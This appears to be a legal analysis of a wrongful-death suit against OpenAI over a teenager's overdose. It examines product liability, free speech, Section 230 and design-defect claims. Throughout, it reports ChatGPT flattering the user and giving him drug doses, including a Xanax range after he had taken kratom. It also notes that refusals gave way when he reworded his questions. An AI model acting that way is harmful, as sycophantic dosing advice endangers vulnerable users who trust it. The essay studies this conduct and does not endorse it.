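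Whether ChatGPT has a uniform design is more contentious. People using the same version of GPT-4o used the same model but got different answers. ChatGPT refused when Nelson asked about a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, but gave a figure when he asked about a "moderate amount". Its memory feature tailored his conversations to him even more. The social media plaintiffs had also alleged that the software was identical for every user. Kuhl accepted that as true and still found no uniform product, because the algorithms adapted to each person. The parents can answer that a car also behaves differently for each driver, yet nobody doubts that it has a design. Their answer works best for a flaw that any persistent user could bring out, such as a tendency to provide numbers after repeated requests.

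Nelson's case is weaker than many of the others on the claim that the design caused the harm. Most of the earlier suits concern flattery and emotional attachment that built up over months, which a lawyer can describe without relying on any single sentence. The Scotts also blame sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or safety. But the last step in their account is a piece of information, ChatGPT's suggestion to take a small amount of Xanax within a given range. A judge who separates design from content will want to know which of them killed Nelson. The parents can point out that ChatGPT refused drug questions in 2023 and answered them in 2025, and that this must reflect a change in the system because the facts about Xanax were the same in both years.

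In its November 25, 2025 reply in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a service and that product-liability law does not apply to it. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), its phrase was "software based service". The label is reasonable because users get access to a model that runs on computers OpenAI controls, and the company can change it overnight or withdraw it, as it did with GPT-4o. But the label in a court filing is no more decisive than an advertisement that calls ChatGPT a product.

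### What Judge Conway and Judge Kuhl decided

The best ruling for the parents came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, argued that product liability does not cover services or intangible content and ideas. Judge Anne Conway disagreed in part in May 2025, holding that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Rinkerman 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

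She based this distinction on two earlier cases. In one, a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for inspiring a player to stab her son, and a Connecticut federal court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its expressive content. In the other, a Lyft driver hit someone, and a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked. Conway found Setzer's case closer to the Lyft case. She reasoned that his conversations with the chatbot may have harmed him, but the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

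Conway let the design and warning claims go ahead, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported. The parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project say she held that Character.AI's language model is a product and "not merely a service". Their summary omits her condition about ideas and expressions, which OpenAI will rely on. Conway was applying Florida law, and no higher court reviewed her ruling. She refused to certify an early appeal, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

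Applying California law, Kuhl gave three reasons for refusing to treat the platforms as products. They are intangible, and they differ from electricity and the other intangible things that courts have treated as products. They have no single function against which to judge a design, since a grandmother may want pictures of her grandchildren while a business wants customers. And the plaintiffs were complaining about a course of conduct, which negligence law handles better. She wrote that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She let the ordinary negligence count proceed against all the companies and a fraudulent-concealment claim proceed against Meta.

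Her point about function applies even more strongly to ChatGPT, which Nelson used for homework and general questions as well as questions about drugs. But two other parts of her reasoning help his parents' case.

The social media plaintiffs said the companies had made their platforms addictive on purpose. Kuhl therefore considered the alleged harms "features", not "bugs", and saw no need for a doctrine designed for unexpected defects. Dangerous drug advice looks much more like a bug, because even if OpenAI deliberately loosened its instructions on drugs, as the parents allege, it presumably did not want ChatGPT to suggest Xanax to someone who had been drinking.

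Kuhl also had to address *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), in which a pilots' chart omitted the highest land near an airport and a plane crashed. A California appeals court held that strict liability could apply to the chart because of the information on it. Kuhl distinguished the case partly because Section 230, the federal law on online content, stood in the way of any complaint by the social media plaintiffs about false information. That law is less of an obstacle for Nelson's parents, so they can argue directly that the advice was wrong. They still have to answer her other distinction, that every pilot got the same faulty chart. The *Restatement* also criticises *Jeppesen* and says misrepresentation is the better claim over a false chart. California allows suits over careless false information that leads to physical injury, but the parents' nine claims do not include one.

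Another trial judge's ruling does not bind the San Francisco court. A month after Kuhl's decision, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, handling similar social media suits in federal court in Oakland, assessed the platforms feature by feature, rejecting the all-or-nothing approach, and let some of the product claims proceed. That method probably gives the parents their best chance in California. They could argue that the memory feature, the training that made GPT-4o agreeable, or the lack of any cutoff after an apparent overdose was defective, without asking a judge to treat every sentence ChatGPT writes as a product.

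No 2026 ruling on a chatbot appears to have settled the question:

- In April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco court ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) mentions no finding on whether ChatGPT is a product.
- A federal judge in the same city let a suit over a murder-suicide go forward that month. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the dispute was over how far it overlapped with a case in state court.
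- In July, the judge in activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over its AI left the novel questions undecided. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she would not throw out even his theory that the chatbot could examine its own programming, because nobody had yet gathered evidence about it.

Starbuck's case may indicate how judges will proceed. When the technology is unfamiliar, the cautious course is to let a claim go to discovery and decide later, which is what most plaintiffs want.

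### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power to punish it. Publishers have relied on this for decades when sued by readers who followed dangerous advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In 1988, a Maryland federal judge had reached a similar result in the case of a nursing student who hurt herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook.

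California courts have been just as protective of entertainment. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed a song for their son's suicide. The Court of Appeal held that they could not recover unless the music was intended to bring about imminent suicide and likely to do so. Nelson's parents could not meet that standard, because nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted him to die.

The Nelsons will prefer *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey, and teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. (Kuhl's ruling mistakenly describes the dead man as a listener chasing the prize.) The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability and said that the First Amendment does not excuse "the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word". *McCollum* is about a work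 released to the general public. A private message telling one person what to take for his nausea is closer to the radio contest in *Weirum*, which prompted people to do something dangerous immediately.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks OpenAI has the stronger argument on speech. He told the Times, in the report carried by The Star, that the protected speakers are the people behind the chatbot, who do what publishers do when they decide "what gets indexed, how to manage the index and what gets output". One objection is that nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence about Xanax or knew of it until long afterwards, whereas a newspaper editor has the chance to read a page before publication. Goldman's description also suits a search engine better than a language model, which composes its text rather than retrieving it from an index of existing pages.

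The parents' own allegations partly support Goldman's argument, however. If OpenAI did instruct the model to "inform - not influence" users about drugs, people at the company chose how ChatGPT should discuss a controversial subject. Many public-health workers would defend that choice, since frank advice can keep drug users alive, and a judge may hesitate to let a jury punish OpenAI for it. The parents would be safer faulting OpenAI for failing to check whether the model's advice was accurate than for letting it discuss drugs at all.

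In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Tech Justice Law Project presents this as a ruling that the outputs "are not protected speech". The Associated Press report in The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), more accurately says that she rejected the argument "at least for now". Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm's decisions are always a person's expression. The Supreme Court has not settled that question, and OpenAI may well win on it eventually. Readers have a strong interest in receiving information whether or not a human wrote it, and it would be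 odd if the government could ban a chatbot from criticising the president.

Establishing that ChatGPT's advice is speech would not end the case, because a doctor's advice is also speech and patients sue over it. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told the Times that the chatbot cases are "on the line between speech and a product". The parents can accept that the advice was speech, but they have to show that holding OpenAI to a standard of care for personal advice would not also expose writers and musicians to liability for their books and songs.

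OpenAI's two defences are in tension. ChatGPT looks like a service because it tailors each answer to the person asking, but that tailoring also makes it unlike a publisher addressing the public. The parents have a similar problem, because the more they stress that ChatGPT acted as Nelson's personal medical adviser, the less it looks like a uniform product.

According to the Times summary of OpenAI's answer in Raine, the company used the First Amendment argument against the court order the family wanted. Courts are more suspicious of orders that forbid future speech than of damages for past speech, so the defence may be strongest against such an order. OpenAI has since raised free speech in federal court in Florida, where Vandana Joshi is suing over her husband's murder in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes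 the company's request to dismiss the case, in which OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Joshi's response. The Florida court could rule before the San Francisco court decides the Nelson case, but its ruling would not bind the San Francisco court.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

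Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Congress passed it in 1996, partly to overrule a New York decision that held an internet company liable for offensive posts because it had deleted some and missed others. Without the law, a forum that tried to remove dangerous drug advice would have risked more liability than one that didn't moderate posts at all.

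The immunity applies only if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else supplied that information. OpenAI probably meets the first condition. The statute covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes some of what ChatGPT does.

The last condition is the hardest for OpenAI to meet. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a content provider, and a company gets no immunity for content it helped to create. GPT-4o, not a forum user, wrote the message Nelson read on May 31. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from text other people had written and was responding to Nelson's prompt. But human authors also learn from other people's books, and asking a question doesn't make someone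 the author of the answer. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry goes beyond picking or digesting content and would not be protected.

Joshi's lawyers thought the defence likely enough to argue against it in advance. According to Rinkerman, they argue in their complaint that ChatGPT actively communicates with users rather than passively storing other people's information, and that OpenAI created and developed the information it used for training. The second argument is weaker than it needs to be, because OpenAI plainly did not write most of its training data and the lawyers need only show that its model wrote the answer.

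OpenAI appears to have invoked Section 230. Press coverage of its November 2025 answer in Raine listed the statute among its defences, although the Times account mentions only causation, the service argument and the First Amendment. Defendants commonly list every defence they might later want, so OpenAI may not expect to win on this one. National Law Review called it "highly unlikely" that AI companies would succeed with the argument.

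California judges have recently read the immunity narrowly even where other people supplied the content. Kuhl held that it did not bar the negligence claim over the platforms' own design. In February 2026, a San Jose judge tentatively reached a similar result in the state's suit against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). OpenAI has a harder argument than those defendants.

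Congress could settle the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue the developers. The bill shows that legislators of both parties see a gap in current law or fear that judges will find one.

### Four comparisons

If Nelson had read the same advice in a printed drug guide, his parents would almost certainly lose a suit against the publisher under *Winter*. Their case therefore depends on what ChatGPT did that a book cannot. It had recorded his drug problem in its memory, took account of how much kratom he said he had swallowed, and offered further help if he still felt sick in an hour. OpenAI can say that a good reference book also has different pages for different readers, but a book cannot choose the page based on symptoms the reader has just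 described.

A search engine that led him to the same dose on a forum would face even less legal risk, because Section 230 would protect it from liability for the post. The comparison is harder when a chatbot searches the web and reports what it found. If ChatGPT quoted a medical site word for word, OpenAI would have a reasonable claim to immunity. If it paraphrased the site and dropped the warning, the better precedent would be *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). In that case, a woman went blind after taking a drug. Pharmacy software had shortened the manufacturer's text and left the most serious warning out of the leaflet. The California Court of Appeal held that Section 230 did not protect the software company. It also let the product claim proceed at that early stage, because the plaintiff was challenging the program, not the information it produced.

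A telephone advice line staffed by nurses is clearly a service. If a nurse told a caller to take Xanax without asking whether he had been drinking, strict liability would not apply, but his family could sue her employer for negligence, and free speech would be a poor defence. OpenAI invites this comparison by calling ChatGPT a service, which is unlikely to help it. It would reply that it never promised users a nurse and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. That may lower the standard of care without making ChatGPT any more like a book.

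The parents' best comparison is a faulty dosing calculator. If an app took a patient's weight and returned a lethal dose, a court could treat it like the chart in *Jeppesen*. The judges in *Winter* suggested as much when they wrote that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". ChatGPT worked much like a dosing calculator in May 2025, when it adjusted a cough-syrup dose for Nelson's weight. The final conversation fits the comparison less well, because the parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT miscalculated. It gave a range for Xanax on the condition that he had taken no other depressants, but never asked him about alcohol. In a calculator, that omission would be a design defect. OpenAI will say that ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot and was not designed to calculate doses.

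## Defective design and failure to warn

If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, Nelson's parents must still show what was wrong with it. In their first four claims, they accuse OpenAI of designing GPT-4o in a dangerous way and of failing to warn users of the danger. They plead each accusation once in strict liability and once in negligence. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) open with the same four claims in the same order.

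### Why each accusation appears twice

On a strict-liability claim, the jury judges the product and can use hindsight, while on a negligence claim it judges OpenAI's conduct by what the company knew or should have known when it built GPT-4o.

The difference affects which evidence matters. The rushed testing of GPT-4o is relevant mainly to the negligence claims, as is the complaint's allegation, quoted by Bloomberg Law, that such personal medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". A company that fails to meet its own standard will have trouble arguing that it acted reasonably, although that standard may be higher than the law requires.

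OpenAI's later improvements to ChatGPT matter mainly to the strict-liability claims. To avoid discouraging repairs, California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's current safeguards identify distress and safely handle harmful requests. The parents could offer those safeguards as evidence that a safer design was possible when their son died.

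Otherwise the two design claims overlap heavily, because a careful company also weighs a danger against the cost of removing it. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court rejected a verdict that a car's design was sound but General Motors was negligent in designing it.

### California's two tests

The tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a defective design in either of two ways.

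Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Because the test covers foreseeable uses, a maker must plan for predictable misuse, and OpenAI could easily have expected people to ask a chatbot about drugs. This weakens a likely defense based on OpenAI's usage policies, which, according to SFGATE, forbid using ChatGPT for illicit activities or tailored medical advice.

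The same court narrowed this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed her car's design for ankle injuries she suffered in a collision. Jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Ordinary drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, but they do not know how its frame should bend in a particular crash.

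Much will therefore depend on how the judge describes ChatGPT's failure. Jurors may well have a view on whether a chatbot should suggest Xanax to someone who has just reported taking too much kratom, though a toxicologist would have to explain how the two drugs interact. They will not have a view on how much earlier text a language model should process. One of Nelson's parents told Scripps News that it had never occurred to them that "a glorified search engine" could give deadly medical advice. OpenAI can answer that most users knew by 2025 that chatbots made mistakes, but someone can know that ChatGPT gets dates wrong and still not expect it to suggest a drug that could stop his breathing.

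Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff needs to prove only that the design was a cause of the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider:

- how serious the danger was
- how likely it was to occur
- whether a safer design was feasible
- what the safer design would have cost
- what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users

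*Barker* requires manufacturers to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks because they hold most of the technical evidence. That helps the parents a good deal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that engineers can push a language model in a certain direction but cannot yet say exactly why it failed. That uncertainty makes it harder for OpenAI to justify the design, but it also makes it harder for the parents to prove causation, since they must connect some feature of the design to what happened on May 31. In the negligence claim, the parents must prove every element.

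### The five features

PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes five features that the complaint challenges: persistent memory, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, a compressed context window and prompts to keep talking.

When a user mentions something that seems worth keeping, ChatGPT's memory feature saves a short note about it and adds that note to the text the model receives in later conversations. The complaint says that OpenAI turned the feature on by default and that one note described Nelson's substance use disorder as "severe". Another, from June 27, 2024, recorded his interest in using drugs. His parents argue that the note about his disorder should have led ChatGPT to stop advising him or refer him to professionals, but instead made the drug advice more personal.

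The notes are strong evidence of what information OpenAI's system held, but they explain the death less well. None of the reported text from May 31 clearly draws on a stored note, since Nelson had typed in the amount of kratom minutes earlier. Without the memory feature, the model would have had less information about his addiction, so the better complaint is that OpenAI built a system that could record an addiction but did not make the record trigger more caution. SFGATE adds that Nelson's prompt history was "100% full" and concludes that past chats heavily influenced the answers. That figure probably comes from ChatGPT's gauge for saved notes, in which case it shows only that there was no room for new ones.

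GPT-4o's humanlike manner comes largely from training. People compare sample answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer, which tends to be fluent and warm. GPT-4o wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy and promised to always be available. On September 3, 2024, it told Nelson, "You're never alone." When he signed off with "love you pookie" after a conversation about Xanax and alcohol, it replied with similar affection and a blue heart. His mother told SFGATE that he had come to feel ChatGPT was his best friend.

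This helps explain why he spent so much time with ChatGPT, but not why he believed what it told him about Xanax. He told his mother he trusted it because it had access to everything on the internet, but that would apply equally to a search engine. The clinical style probably did more to persuade him than the affection. The last answer had headings, a ranked plan and a range in milligrams, and looked as if a professional had written it.

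Sycophancy has a similar origin, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI has come close to admitting this. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then wrote that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", which both the Nelson and Lines complaints quote. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To help prove negligence, the parents can also cite OpenAI's acknowledgments that it had not been testing specifically for sycophancy before releases and that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

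The admission is narrower than the complaints suggest, because it concerned one update, which OpenAI had withdrawn about a month before Nelson died. But the withdrawal did not fix the problem. SFGATE quotes a conversation about cough syrup in which Nelson said he might take twice as much next time, and ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts" and told him, "You're doing this right." This appears to be the conversation that PPC Land dates to May 26.

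Of the five features, sycophancy has the best-supported link to the harm. The parents allege that even mild displeasure from Nelson could make ChatGPT reverse its advice, and in the logs he gets answers by rewording questions or asking not to hear about the dangers. The link to the final answer is weaker, since no one reports that he argued with ChatGPT that night. The parents can argue that his question, whether Xanax would help "in small amounts", encouraged a yes, and that ChatGPT gave him one despite its own warning.

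The context-window allegation is the weakest. A context window is the most text a model can process at once. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed window, so that earlier warnings dropped out and each answer treated Nelson's growing drug use as normal. Part of this is accurate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version in force when Nelson died, says that the system truncates very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts are still available to the model.

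But GPT-4o itself could process 128,000 tokens, as many as its immediate predecessor and about 16 times as many as the original GPT-4. "Compressed" fairly describes only the lower limits OpenAI set in the ChatGPT app, which were roughly 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) on free accounts and 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) on the standard paid plan.

A larger context window would not have restored the early refusals, because Nelson received them in separate conversations, and a new conversation starts without the text of old ones, apart from whatever the memory feature supplies. The tendency to refuse comes from training, so losing old messages does not remove it. Truncation might have affected the ten-hour exchange on May 17, but there is no sign of it on May 31, when the final answer took account of the kratom and included a warning about the combination. OpenAI has said that safety training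 can degrade in long exchanges, so a larger window might even have made things worse by keeping more of Nelson's discussion of drugs in context. The complete logs and his subscription plan would resolve most of these questions.

The last feature is ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with an offer or a question. Tech Justice Law alleges the same of Lines's conversations, in which ChatGPT asked what he felt "called to do next" while he was in a manic episode. When Nelson wrote that he had got stuck in a loop of asking it things, ChatGPT replied, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes tests in which the chatbot also volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time, including playlists for a drug-fuelled party.

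The parents say OpenAI built this in to increase use, and they point to Nelson's rising message count. The count doesn't explain why he used ChatGPT more. OpenAI sold no advertising in ChatGPT in 2025, so extra messages from a subscriber cost it money, though a habitual user is less likely to cancel. The closing offer on May 31 came after the suggestion of Xanax and cannot have prompted it. If anything, ChatGPT asked too few questions that night. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

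The two tests treat the five features quite differently:

| Feature | Consumer expectations | Risk-benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Users may expect more caution from software that has stored a note about their addiction | Useful to most people; extra caution after such a note would cost little |
| Humanlike manner | Visible from the first message, so hard to call a hidden danger | Many users like it; a plainer style for medical questions is feasible, but its safety value is uncertain |
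| Sycophancy | Few people expect safety advice to change because they complained | Little benefit to set against the risk, and OpenAI has shown that it can reduce it |
| Context window | Too technical for everyday experience | A larger window costs more to run and might not have helped |
| Prompts to keep talking | Familiar from other apps | Helpful for ordinary tasks; OpenAI could turn them off when a user describes an overdose |

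In the last conversation, the model gave a dose for a sedative without first finding out what else the user had taken, a failure that none of the five exactly describes. The parents' design claim would be stronger if it centred on that missing check and used sycophancy to explain the months before it.

### The Model Spec allegation

The parents say ChatGPT stopped refusing because of the Model Spec. According to PPC Land's summary, they allege that an updated version told GPT-4o to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use, not to try to change anyone's mind, and not to seem "judgmental" or "preachy". The document also acknowledged that information alone can influence people, but the parents say it still kept the model from talking users out of taking drugs.

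The quoted language is real, but most of it concerns something else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) appeared on May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o, and was a first draft rather than an update. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours, which ranked below the document's firm rules. This default is about beliefs, and the example, as *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* recounts it, is a user who insists that the Earth is flat. Telling a user that a mixture of drugs can stop his breathing informs him, even if it also changes his mind.

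The word "preachy" comes from the draft reprinted online as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, which says that a refusal should be one sentence long and never preachy. This advice assumes that the model will sometimes refuse. Under the draft's firm rules, the model must not facilitate illegal activity or encourage or enable self-harm. On medical subjects, it should provide information but stop short of regulated advice. A model that followed all these instructions would have treated Nelson better than GPT-4o did.

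The dates also pose a problem for the parents. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from material that had guided earlier training. The published text therefore cannot have produced the model released five days later, though the ideas behind it may have. By April 2025, OpenAI was training its models to follow the document but conceded that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document partly a description of how OpenAI's models behave and partly a target.

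The parents could make a better argument than the one they make, which is that OpenAI may have trained its models to avoid lecturing more successfully than it trained them to avoid giving medical advice. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found a similar pattern. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, followed the rules 79 percent of the time on average but did worse on regulated advice, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgmental refusals. Nelson was using a different model, so the audit is only suggestive. The instructions OpenAI gave the people who rated GPT-4o's answers would be much better evidence, and the parents can ask for them in discovery.

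### Refusal as the safer design

The parents propose an alternative design that OpenAI had already sold. According to Engadget's report on the complaint, the model Nelson used before GPT-4o refused his drug questions and warned him that drugs could seriously harm his health. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that refusal was impossible or too expensive.

The old refusals were probably learned from examples, although PPC Land calls them "hard-coded". Chatbots mostly learn when to refuse this way, which is why rewording a question can get around a refusal. A hard-coded refusal would need a separate program to check each answer and block any that gave a recreational dose. OpenAI could build such a program, but it would sometimes block answers to patients asking about their own prescriptions.

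The earlier models did not give better health answers. GPT-4o scored 32 percent on realistic conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's own health test, and 0 percent on hard ones, according to figures SFGATE cites. (Graders award points for what a good answer should include and deduct them for harmful content, so 0 percent does not mean every answer was wrong.) GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind free ChatGPT accounts in 2023, scored 16 percent, but it answered fewer dangerous questions. OpenAI published the 32 percent figure in May 2025, less than three weeks before Nelson died, so it knew by then that GPT-4o was a poor source of health advice.

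Refusing to answer also has disadvantages for users, which the jury must consider under *Barker*. When ChatGPT refused to answer his question about kratom in November 2023, Nelson typed, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab, having learned nothing about how to avoid an overdose.

Many public-health workers would see that as a failure. Harm reduction is the practice of making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop first. Its methods include clean syringes, strips that detect fentanyl, naloxone to reverse opioid overdoses, and plain information about which drugs are deadly together. The argument for frank answers is that people who get a refusal will ask friends or strangers on a forum instead. This argument is serious, especially for users who avoid doctors for fear of judgment or arrest. But nobody seems to have measured where people go after a chatbot refuses,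 or whether they fare worse.

Some of what ChatGPT told Nelson fits this approach. It treated the reported Xanax overdose as an emergency and explained that mixing certain drugs could stop his breathing. One of its two plans for lowering his kratom tolerance was a gradual taper, although PPC Land reports that it also recommended phenibut to ease withdrawal. Phenibut is a depressant that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and it can itself cause addiction within days.

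Much of ChatGPT's other advice does not fit harm reduction. A harm-reduction worker would not write "Hell yes" and recommend more cough syrup for stronger hallucinations, or explain how to lower a tolerance so that one Xanax tablet would have a stronger effect. On May 17, ChatGPT reassured Nelson about his blurred vision after he asked not to hear about the dangers. Smolin told SFGATE that he would have told Nelson that the worry was justified and that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

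The final answer also falls outside harm reduction, which makes it safer to take a drug that the person will take anyway. Nelson had already taken the kratom, but he had only asked about Xanax, so the least harmful advice was not to take the Xanax. Smolin said he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone using kratom. A careful harm reduction worker would also have asked about alcohol, told Nelson not to be alone and described the signs that his breathing was failing.

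This suggests a narrower alternative than the complaint's, in which ChatGPT would answer questions about interactions and overdoses but decline to suggest recreational doses or new combinations. The parents can win with that design as easily as with blanket refusal, since either would probably have kept the Xanax dose range out of ChatGPT's final answer. OpenAI would also have a harder time arguing that the narrower design harms drug users.

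### What OpenAI had to warn about

Under strict liability in California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew of, or could have known of from the best scientific knowledge available, if ordinary users would not recognise them. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court explained that a company could defend a negligence claim, but not a strict liability claim, by showing that it reasonably judged a known risk too small to mention. Strict liability is closer to negligence for warnings than for design, because it does not require a warning about a risk that nobody could have discovered.

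The two dangers were that Xanax, kratom and alcohol together can stop a person's breathing, and that ChatGPT could give confident but wrong advice about such mixtures.

OpenAI can argue that the first danger comes from other companies' products. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer generally need not warn about hazards in products that other firms make. The court allowed an exception where the defendant played a substantial part in creating a harmful combined use, and advice to add one drug to another fits that description well. In the Florida State University case, according to Law360, OpenAI denied any duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. That argument is of limited use here because that suit concerns harm to other people, whereas Nelson was using ChatGPT himself.

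The parents have a better claim on the second danger. Seven weeks before Nelson's death, OpenAI listed "incorrect medication dosages" in the Model Spec as an example of a mistake its models might make, so it cannot say it was unaware of the risk. It had also just withdrawn the sycophantic update. The warning about safety training in long conversations did not come until August 2025, so the parents will need internal documents to show that OpenAI knew of the problem or could have found it by May.

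Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but users could not easily have worked out that one might refuse a drug question one day and answer a reworded version the next, or that it might become less careful as a conversation went on. Nelson may have noticed that rewording a question could get an answer, but he may have taken this to mean that the new question was safer.

### The cautions Nelson received

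OpenAI's general disclaimers offered little warning. A line below the chat box said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The terms of use said not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. Neither mentioned drugs, and a user could reasonably take the first to mean errors such as wrong dates or bad arithmetic. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health exists "to support, not replace, medical care" dates from January 2026, more than seven months after Nelson's death.

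The cautions inside the conversations were much more specific. ChatGPT repeatedly warned Nelson that mixing certain drugs was a "respiratory arrest risk", according to the Ars Technica article *Teen trusted ChatGPT to help him "safely" experiment with drugs, logs show*. On May 31, it made avoiding other depressants, such as alcohol, a condition of taking Xanax. That condition is OpenAI's best evidence on the warning claims because it named alcohol, one of the drugs that killed him.

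ChatGPT's answer also contained a mistake. Kratom is a depressant at high doses, and Nelson had just reported taking a lot of it. By ChatGPT's own condition, he should not have taken Xanax even if he had been sober. ChatGPT did not tell him this. It presented the condition as one he might meet, said that Xanax could "smooth out the tail end of the high", and gave a range.

Under California law, a company can undo its own warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a drug maker had printed adequate warnings about an antibiotic but promoted it so heavily to doctors that they discounted the danger. The California Supreme Court upheld the company's liability. The reasoning carries over easily to a chatbot's reply, even though a reply differs from marketing. A reader who sees a warning and a recommendation in the same message will probably conclude that the recommendation already accounts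 for the danger. Massachusetts's highest court used related reasoning in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002). A pharmacy had given a patient a list of side effects that omitted a serious one, and the court held that by providing a list that looked complete, the pharmacy had taken on a duty to make it complete.

The May 17 conversation further weakened the later warning, because by May 31 Nelson had both ChatGPT's reassurance about the same mixture and his own survival as reasons to think a small dose was manageable. The parents would do better to argue that ChatGPT gave warnings and then taught him to discount them than to claim, as the Tech Justice Law press release does, that it did not offer "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal".

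### Whether he would have heeded a fuller warning

The parents must also show that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the death. Some states presume that people heed warnings, but California courts have not adopted that presumption, and Nelson cannot testify about what he would have done if warned.

*Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) limits which warnings the parents can usefully challenge. A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin without asking anyone to translate the English label, and the child developed Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The California Supreme Court found no causal link between the label and the injury because the mother had not relied on it. If Nelson never read OpenAI's terms, better wording there would have made no difference. The parents therefore need to argue that OpenAI should have put a warning in the conversation itself, where he would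 have seen it.

The evidence about how he would have reacted to a refusal is mixed. He was at first trying to avoid an overdose, and Virdi, in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, describes 18 months of questions about doses, combinations and side effects. Asking so often suggests that he was at least open to being told no.

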